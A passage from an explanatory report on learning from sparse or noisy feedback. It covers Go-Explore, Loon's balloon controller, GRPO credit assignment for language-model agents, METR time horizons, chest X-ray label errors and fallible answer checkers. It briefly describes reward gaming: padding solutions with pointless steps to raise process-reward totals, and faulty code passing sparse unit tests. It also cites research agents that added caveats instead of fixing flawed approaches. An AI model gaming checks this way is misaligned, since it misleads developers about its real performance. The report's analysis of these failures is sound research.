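| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | No |
| Salimans and Chen, one human demonstration | about 10,000 | Yes |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Yes |
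| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | Yes |
| Go-Explore, told the position and keys | 1,731,645 | Yes |

MEME succeeds Agent57, which DeepMind (2020) used to pass its human baseline on the hardest Atari games. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

### From the emulator to real tasks

Every score above 15,000 in the table came from a method that could reset the game to an earlier moment. The trained agents play without resets but needed them to learn so well. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that such resets are often impractical on physical systems. A doctor can't return a patient to yesterday's condition to try another drug. An agent can also fail repeatedly in the game without harming anyone, whereas the first failure on a road or in a hospital ward may kill someone.

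Simulation removes both obstacles, and Ecoffet and colleagues used it to test Go-Explore on a robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. The arm received a reward only when the object was in place. A standard method found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves in about 20 million frames, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials, though these were also simulated.

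A simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real system. For an Atari agent the resemblance is perfect, because the emulator is the game. Even so, a single change to the controls lowered the score of Salimans and Chen's agent by about 87%. Simulated patients and traffic differ from real ones in many more ways, most of them unknown.

Training in simulation can work. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Candido, then Loon's chief technology officer, describes how the company trained a controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020)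 reports that the researchers added random noise to the wind data so that the controller encountered a range of possible winds. A separate safety layer checked the controller's commands.

Loon then tested the controller over the Pacific for 39 days, at a place where its hand-designed predecessor was known to do very well. Balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total under the new controller. They stayed within 50 km of their target more of the time than balloons under the old one, and used less power. Loon soon put the controller into normal operation and used it until the company closed in 2021.

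Loon's engineers had a good simulator, plentiful feedback and a task in which a mistake usually meant only that a balloon drifted out of range. According to *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025), the reward counted every step within range, decreased smoothly outside it and included a term for power use. With three choices every three minutes, two days of flight allow 3⁹⁶⁰ different sequences, a number with 459 digits. The controller didn't have to search blindly for one particular sequence, which would have been hopeless, because it received feedback at every step of simulated flight.

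## Language-model agents graded once, at the end of a long task

Unlike Loon's balloon controller, a language model learning to repair software usually gets feedback only once, after it has finished, on whether the program now passes its tests. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, so that it can run a program or edit a file, read the result and choose what to do next. Each such exchange is a turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt and received a single 1 or 0 as feedback on the whole attempt.

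### The same credit for every token

Training of this kind starts from a model that can already write and program to some degree. Engineers give it a task, let it make several attempts and have a program check each result. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then compares the attempts with one another. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

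success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

These numbers are the advantages. The training program raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, with a weight of 0.58. The division gives rarer successes more weight. With one success in eight, the successful attempt would get +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Zhang gives a simpler version without the division.

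If an agent deletes a file it needs at turn 3 and then does 61 turns of sound work, every token of that work gets the same −0.58 as the deletion. Over many attempts, much of this error averages out, because sound work appears more often in successes than in failures. The averaging takes longer when attempts are longer, because each grade applies to more tokens.

GRPO also needs both successes and failures in the same group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. For a task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, this happens in 0.999⁸, or 99.2%, of groups. At 131,000 tokens an attempt, the model would write about 131 million tokens for each success. This is the same problem as finding the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, except that each attempt takes far more computation.

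Information theory gives a second way to measure the loss. If the model succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A verdict is most informative when it is hardest to predict, which is at a success rate of 50%.

| Success rate | Information per verdict | Groups of eight with no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
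| 25% | 0.81 bits | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 99.2% |

Engineers can avoid the bottom rows by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. But as models improve, the tasks they solve about half the time get longer, so each grade takes more time to obtain.

### Ord's argument about information

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pre-training and reinforcement learning supply. In pre-training, which comes first, a language model predicts each next token of existing text and is immediately shown the right one. Ord estimates that a token supplies at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of pre-training, when the model can already guess much of the text. Ten thousand tokens of pre-training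 therefore supply about 30,000 bits, while a reasoning attempt of the same length that ends in "right" or "wrong" supplies at most one. Ord guesses that an agent's attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two runs to a million tokens, which makes the ratio about 3 million to one.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters very little.

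A stronger reason for caution is that models trained this way have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and done demanding software work. Ord's best guess at the explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pre-training supplied breadth. He points out that DeepMind's early Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another.

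Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare two uses of extra computing. Giving a model 100 times as much computing when it answers a question produced roughly the same gain as giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

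Low information per token can't by itself explain poor scaling. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pre-training, it would start far behind but gain just as much from each tenfold increase in computing. The returns get worse only if the information per token falls during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the computing yields only ten times as many grades. Ord's ratios are best read as a reason to look for richer feedback, since they don't establish a limit on what a given amount of training can achieve.

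### Finding the step that mattered

Researchers worked on credit assignment long before language models. In the corridor example, temporal-difference learning passed the value of the dock back by one square per run. Eligibility traces speed this up. The program gives each square a trace, which it sets to 1 when the robot visits and multiplies by γλ at every later step. λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When the robot does better than expected, the program raises all the estimates at once, each in proportion to its trace. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the starting square's trace is 0.891⁸, or 0.40, when the robot docks. If an update closes a tenth of the gap, the first run raises the starting square's estimate by 0.04. Without traces, that estimate first rose on the ninth run, by a billionth.

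But a trace fades to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size after 100 steps at these settings. Setting both γ and λ to 1 stops the fading but turns the method into Monte Carlo learning, which is noisy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method for training language models, uses the same γλ weighting to give each token its own advantage. A second network, the critic, estimates from the text so far how likely the attempt is to succeed. Zhang notes that a critic is notoriously hard to train for texts of thousands of tokens. GRPO has no critic, so it needs less computation but gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

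RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, assigns credit more directly, according to how much each step changes the predicted result. Suppose a software repair starts with a predicted 0.30 chance of success.

| Step | Prediction afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Tidies a comment | 0.70 | 0 |
| Deletes a needed file | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Submits, and the tests fail | 0 | −0.10 |

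The credits add up to −0.30, the difference between the result and the first prediction. GRPO would have penalized finding the function as heavily as deleting the file. The predictor is the weak point because it also has to learn from final results, and until it has trained on enough of them, its credits may be no better than guesses.

### Methods for language models

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose a core method of assigning credit. It distinguishes reasoning, where the model writes a single answer of about 500 to 30,000 tokens or more, from agents' work, which can run to 100 turns or more and hundreds of thousands of tokens. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. Agents also have to deal with changing pages and failing tools, and they often can't see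 everything that affects the result. Of the core methods, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or both, and four divide credit among several agents working together.

One approach is to grade each step of a solution. A model trained to do this is called a process reward model. Having people label its training data would be slow, so Math-Shepherd produces the labels automatically. It has a language model finish the solution several times from each step, and labels the step correct if enough of the attempts reach the right answer. The label is only a proxy for correctness, because the model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

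If training adds up the marks for each step, a model can raise its total by padding a solution with safe, pointless steps. Four steps marked 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 2.8, and two more steps marked 0.9 raise the total to 4.6 without correcting the error in the third step. A method called PURE instead uses the lowest mark, which stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds.

A second approach, branching, measures a step's effect during training without a marking model. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and only one of eight from just after it, the step was probably a mistake. VinePPO uses averages of this kind in place of PPO's critic. Zhang reports that in the same study it did better than PPO on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. Branching requires generating more text, however. Eight continuations from each of 20 steps make 160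 partial solutions, or about as many tokens as 80 full ones. To make up for this, the method has to learn much more from each solution than PPO does.

Branching is harder for agents because engineers must restore the files, web pages and everything else the agent has changed, as Go-Explore restored the emulator. Replaying the conversation is not enough. Zhang proves that when a record omits something that affected both the action and the result, it may be impossible to tell from the record even whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent sometimes clears a shopping basket before placing an order, depending on a notice that the log leaves out, and every order goes through. The log would be the same whether clearing the basket was essential whenever the agent did it and harmless otherwise, or leaving the basket alone was essential whenever the agent did that.

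Other methods delete a step and measure how much the chance of a correct answer drops. One of these, SPRO, needs no separate reward model, and its developers report 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO. For agents, Zhang cites the ArCHer experiment, in which PPO with a reward only at the end failed to learn multi-turn tasks, while a version with an added critic that estimated the value of whole turns succeeded. In another study, agents trained on final outcomes began repeating themselves.

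VinePPO, SPRO and ArCHer each outperformed a coarser method in their own study, which is reasonably good evidence that finer credit assignment helps. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Zhang declines to rank the methods across papers because the models, tasks and computing budgets differ, and asks researchers to match all three before attributing a gain to the method. SPRO's speed-up was measured on reasoning problems and shouldn't be expected to carry over to tasks of 100 turns.

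### Reliability over long tasks

Long tasks are hard even for a well-trained agent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To complete it 80% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.8% per step. Catching and repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent with 99% success per step repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective failure rate falls to 0.1% per step and it completes the task 90% of the time.

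METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how agents' success declines as tasks get longer. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the progress of newer models mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

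METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both express the difficulty of the work in human time, and agents usually finish it several times faster than people.

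In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI's older GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

These gaps are wider than compounding errors alone would produce. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (the ratio of log 0.5 to log 0.8). For GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5, and for Mythos Preview it was at least 4. One reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours,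 GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly measures which tasks the agent can do at all. A user who knows which tasks those are can rely on the agent more than its horizon suggests.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliable performance can't be inferred from a 50% success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The longest horizons are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR described estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

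Some doublings of the horizon are also larger advances than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

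A larger reservation is that METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can score, and gave them to people who were new to the project and so probably slower than a regular employee. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too artificial to support forecasts about real jobs, and quotes METR's own list of differences. For instance, few of the tasks involve heavy penalties for mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

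METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

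Figures from inside the AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

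Naam uses such data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison with METR's 4 hours is rough, because an employee who knows the code may need much less time than METR's testers took. For someone deciding what to delegate, though, the company figures are more relevant, at least for research of this kind.

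### The link to sparse feedback

Training on final verdicts may help explain why agents that sometimes succeed at a task don't do so reliably. Ord observes that verdicts carry little information when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. At a 99% success rate, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain no failure and so provide no training signal, which means the last errors take a lot of training to remove.

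This may account for the gap that METR measured, but that is conjecture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. This is consistent with feedback being the bottleneck, but AI companies also deliberately concentrated on those subjects. The finding also concerns whether a verdict is available at all, not how finely training divides the credit.

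Failures on open-ended work are similarly hard to interpret. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They might have behaved this way because they had never learned which early choices lead to late failures, or simply because they had little practice at research.

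METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, which is evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Dependable success has grown about as fast as occasional success while companies relied heavily on final outcomes for training. A direct test, which no one seems to have run yet, would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks with the same amount of computing, one graded on the final outcome and the other given credit for each step, and compare their horizons at both levels.

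## Chest X-rays: learning from labels that are often wrong

A software agent may get one grade for hours of work, whereas developers can train a program that reads chest X-rays on hundreds of thousands of images, each with labels for a dozen or so findings. But many of those labels are wrong. As with the spam filter, the harm depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### From report to label

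When a hospital takes a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a report on it in ordinary prose. But training a model requires yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Having radiologists go back over every image would be slow and expensive, so the makers of the large public collections used software to extract the labels from the reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reviews the collections behind most research in the field, including ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health), CheXpert (224,316 from Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (377,110 from a Boston hospital).

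CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same labelling software. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, the software first searches a report for phrases that radiologists listed. It then uses rules of grammar to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations. It counts a mention that fits none of the rules as positive, and leaves the label blank for any observation the report never mentions.

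Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that the software mislabelled. The patient had a history of lymphoma and a fever, and the doctors wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

Hedged phrases cause a different kind of error. Radiologists often write "probable" or "cannot exclude" because an X-ray doesn't settle the question. ChestX-ray14 often reduces such phrases to yes or no. CheXpert has an "uncertain" category, but anyone training a yes-or-no classifier on it still has to decide how to treat that category, and "probable pneumonia" then gets the same label as "pneumonia cannot be excluded".

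The collections also define their findings differently. ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for a mass and a nodule, while CheXpert has a single label for a lung lesion. To compare them, Rafferty and Rajan had to count all three as lung cancer, although many nodules are harmless. *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Abdalla and Fine, 2023) compared the lists of findings used by ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and one commercial program, and found less than 50% agreement between them.

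Even software that read every report perfectly would give some images the wrong label. The radiologist may have known the patient's history, but the network is given only the image. One report often covers a front view and a side view, so both images get the same labels even if a finding is visible in only one.

How often the labels are wrong depends heavily on the question. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares the CheXpert software with a newer program, CheXbert, on the MIMIC-CXR reports. Their disagreement rate was 39.1% for an enlarged heart and 10.1% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The labels are much more accurate on the broad question of whether an X-ray is abnormal. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels extracted from reports matched the consensus of three radiologists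 96.95% of the time.

### Radiologists disagree too

Hiring radiologists to label the images avoids the software's mistakes, but radiologists also disagree with one another. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled the same 100 X-rays twice. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 depending on the label. They agreed more on what the image showed than on what disease it meant. On a similar scale, individual radiologists' agreement with their own earlier labels ranged from 0.26 to 1. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of variability between and within observers that range from 5% to 40% across medical specialties.

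A majority vote hides this disagreement without removing it. Eight radiologists labelled the 500 images in CheXpert's test set. Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko (2019), in *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*, define the correct label as the majority vote of five of the eight, chosen at random. If the eight are evenly split over whether an image shows pneumonia, half of the 56 possible panels would label it pneumonia. If only three of the eight see pneumonia, 10 of the panels still would. Abdalla and Fine simulated different panels to measure this effect, and recommend that researchers report how noisy their labels are.

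### When errors cancel out

Suppose that patients whose X-rays look like x have a probability p(x) of being ill, and that a careless clerk flips every label with the same probability η (eta). The share of these patients whose label says "ill" is then

P(label says ill) = (1 − η)·p(x) + η·(1 − p(x)) = η + (1 − 2η)·p(x)

If η is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when p(x) is above 50%. With enough data, a classifier that answers "ill" whenever illness is more likely than not will therefore give the same answers whether it learns from the clerk's labels or from perfect ones. The clerk's labels require more data because the flips shrink every difference between patients to 1 − 2η of its true size, which multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)². The classifier needs about 1.6 times as many examples at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

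The result changes if the labels miss a share α of the ill and mark a different share β of the healthy as ill:

P(label says ill) = β + (1 − α − β)·p(x)

With α at 40% and β at 2%, the share of "ill" labels doesn't pass 50% until p(x) reaches 83%, so the classifier will call a patient healthy even if they have an 80% chance of being ill. The developer can fix this fairly easily by lowering the threshold for an alarm, because patients with a higher risk still get higher scores as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

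No threshold can correct for label errors that depend on the image. Suppose one patient has a faint shadow and a 70% chance of pneumonia. Radiologists hedge about faint shadows, so the software records only 40% of the pneumonia cases among such patients, and 28% of these patients are labelled as having pneumonia. Another patient has a dense shadow and a 40% chance of pneumonia, but the software records 95% of the pneumonia cases among patients like this one, so 38% of them get the label. A network trained on these labels will wrongly rank the second patient above the first, and more labels from the same source won't help. Many errors in report-mined labels are probably of this kind, because a radiologist's wording depends on how clear the image is.

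Wrong labels can also affect conditions whose own labels are correct. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, corrupted the labels of every class but one. With CT images of organs, which look different from one another, the network still recognised the correctly labelled organ. With microscope images of similar-looking tissues, its accuracy on the correctly labelled tissue varied widely and in one case improved.

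### Three ways to train on wrong labels

Forward loss correction builds the labeller's error rates into training. The developer puts them in a matrix with one row for each true condition and one column for each label:

| | Label: ill | Label: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truly healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose the network gives a patient a 99% chance of being ill, but the label is "healthy". Ordinary training would treat this as an error of 0.99 and make a large adjustment to the weights. With the correction, the program calculates how likely a "healthy" label would be if the network's estimate were right: 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 11%. This makes the label less surprising, and the adjustment is only about a thirteenth as large. After training, the developer discards the matrix and uses the network's estimate of illness. Chapelle's model of late purchases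 works the same way, with error rates that shrink as a click gets older, and researchers have adapted the idea to rewards from fallible checkers.

The method depends on accurate estimates of the error rates, which can come from having experts check a sample. According to *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, two radiologists labelled 1,000 CheXpert reports by hand, and two labelled 687 from MIMIC-CXR. Checking against reports measures how accurately the software labels them, but doesn't catch mistakes in the reports themselves. Using a single matrix also means assuming that the error rate is the same for every image of a given condition, which is unlikely given the hedging in reports.

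A second approach is to guess which labels are wrong. Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions, so early in training, an example with a large loss (a measure of the network's error) is more likely to have a wrong label. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix also separates examples by loss, but it keeps the high-loss images and replaces their labels with the networks' predictions.

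The third approach is to keep the radiologist's doubts. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, turn the wording of each report into a score u from −3 (definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). Their formulas for the number that the network learns to predict simplify to

target = 0.5 + 0.2085·u

The target is 0.5 for an ambiguous finding, 0.71 for a moderately confident one, 0.92 for a highly confident one and 1.13 for a definite one. The target of 1.13 pushes the network's output higher than an ordinary label of 1 would. For 13 of 14 findings, Zhang and colleagues report the highest AUROC of the methods they compared, including 0.779 for pneumonia against 0.758 for the runner-up. But their test labels also came from reports, so the gain might partly reflect better prediction of what radiologists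 write.

### How well the corrections work

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten correction methods on seven sets of medical images. They added artificial errors to the labels of microscope images of nine tissue types. When training stopped at the point where the network did best on a separate set of noisy labels, an ordinary network without any correction identified 93% of the test images correctly with random errors at a rate of 50%, but only 76% with errors at the same rate that depended on the image. The theory predicts this difference. When training continued, the network memorised wrong labels and its accuracy fell to between 52% and 57% with both kinds of error.

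The CheXpert test used real labelling errors. The networks trained on labels extracted from radiology reports and had to choose among five findings. Eight radiologists provided the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over the last five rounds of training.

| Method | Tissue images, 50% image-dependent errors | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| SCE (a loss less sensitive to wrong labels) | 56.2% | 40.5% |
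| VolMinNet (estimates the error matrix) | 54.0% | 28.6% |
| Co-teaching | 86.5% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 82.4% | 21.2% |

The methods that worked best on artificial errors did worse on real errors than no correction. DivideMix was about as accurate as guessing among five answers. The low accuracies are weak evidence about commercial products, because the test used a simplified task and counted every "uncertain" training label as negative. But the comparison between methods gives good reason to doubt any correction that has been tested only on artificial errors.

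Rare diseases are part of the explanation. A network has a large loss on examples of a rare disease because it has seen few of them, and a selection method can wrongly treat this as a sign of wrong labels. In a test on skin lesions with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare conditions and then recognised neither. Ma and colleagues used a separate selection threshold for each disease, along with other changes, and raised DivideMix's score on CheXpert from 21.2% to 35.0%, which is still below the score of the network with no correction.

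### What wrong labels do to a test

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the test labels miss 10% of the ill and mark 5% of the healthy as ill. A perfect reader, who flags exactly the 100 ill patients, would get these results:

| | Label: ill | Label: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (truly ill) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged (truly healthy) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

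Of the 135 patients labeled ill, the reader has flagged 90, so the reader's sensitivity appears to be 67%. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were ill, the same error rates would reduce this apparent sensitivity to 15%. A program that had learned to reproduce the labels exactly, including the mistakes, would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. A radiologist can therefore score lower than such a program on labels mined from reports, even when the radiologist is right more often.

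Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, and then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Large networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than small ones did, so correcting the labels favoured the small networks and could change which network scored higher. Medical labels are likely to be less accurate, because most of these test sets contain everyday material that anyone can check.

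### Recognising the hospital

A network can also score well by learning which hospital system an X-ray came from instead of what pneumonia looks like. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, using no other information, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Networks could do this easily, because they identified the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

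A network trained on X-rays from both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems but only 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues chose training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both systems or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference raised the network's score on new images from the two training systems but not on images from Indiana. This makes it hard to attribute the drop to Indiana's patients or scanners alone.

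Rafferty and Rajan also found that a network could tell the public collections apart almost perfectly. They point out that tubes and chest drains can act as cues. A network that finds collapsed lungs by looking for the drain used to treat them would miss patients who still need treatment. In their tests, one network's average AUROC fell from 0.944 on PadChest, a Spanish collection, to 0.646 on CheXpert. Some networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did no better than guessing on CheXpert, even though the same software had labelled both. Such a complete failure suggests that differences in image processing between the collections also played a part.

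### Programs compared with radiologists

A program trained on noisy labels can still perform well. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018) describes CheXNeXt, a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Nine radiologists, three of them still in training, read 420 of the collection's images. The reference standard was the majority vote of three other radiologists, all chest specialists. CheXNeXt did at least as well as the nine readers on 11 of the 14 findings and worse on the other three, which included an enlarged heart. However, the test set contained far more disease than an ordinary ward would, and the readers had no information about the patients, not even the clinical history they normally have.

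In more recent tests, language models often answer questions about an X-ray. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 200 cases to three radiology residents and to MedGemma, a model from Google. MedGemma answered 83.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the best resident answered 77.3% correctly. The questions and answers came from radiologists' reports, so the test measures agreement with those reports. Residents are still in training, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than a qualified radiologist.

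The most informative comparison used a reference standard set by a panel of experts, who had decided afterwards which patients had pneumonia using all the available clinical information, including CT scans, rather than the X-ray alone. It comes from *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues, 2024), which covered 430 patients from two earlier studies of suspected pneumonia.

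| Reader | First study (200 patients) | Second study (230 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Program, X-ray | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| Radiologists, X-ray | 71.0% and 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Radiologists, CT scan | 79.0% | 89.6% |

The program was about as accurate as the radiologists and more accurate than the emergency physicians. The comparison favors the readings of CT scans, because the panel also had the scans. Even so, the radiologists' X-ray readings were wrong for about a quarter or more of these patients. For patients like these, labels from X-ray reports would contain many errors even if the software extracted every word correctly. Labels based on CT scans taken at about the same time should be more accurate, but they would exist only for patients whose doctors had ordered a scan.

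## Language models trained on the verdicts of fallible checkers

Developers set the labels in a chest X-ray collection before training starts, but in reinforcement learning a checker has to grade a language model's answers during training. The checker usually gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects, and the training algorithm GRPO then makes the accepted answers more likely. Wrong verdicts, like wrong labels, make the training signal less accurate. They also change the answers the model writes later, which can lead to more wrong verdicts.

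### Three kinds of checker

In mathematics, a program usually extracts the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. The program's errors are mostly rejections of right answers, for example when the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, compiled 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that matching programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were right. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings that few people look at. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites. One of them also accepted answers that were off by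 one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against unit tests, which compare its results on chosen inputs with the expected ones. A faulty program passes if it fails only on untested inputs. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

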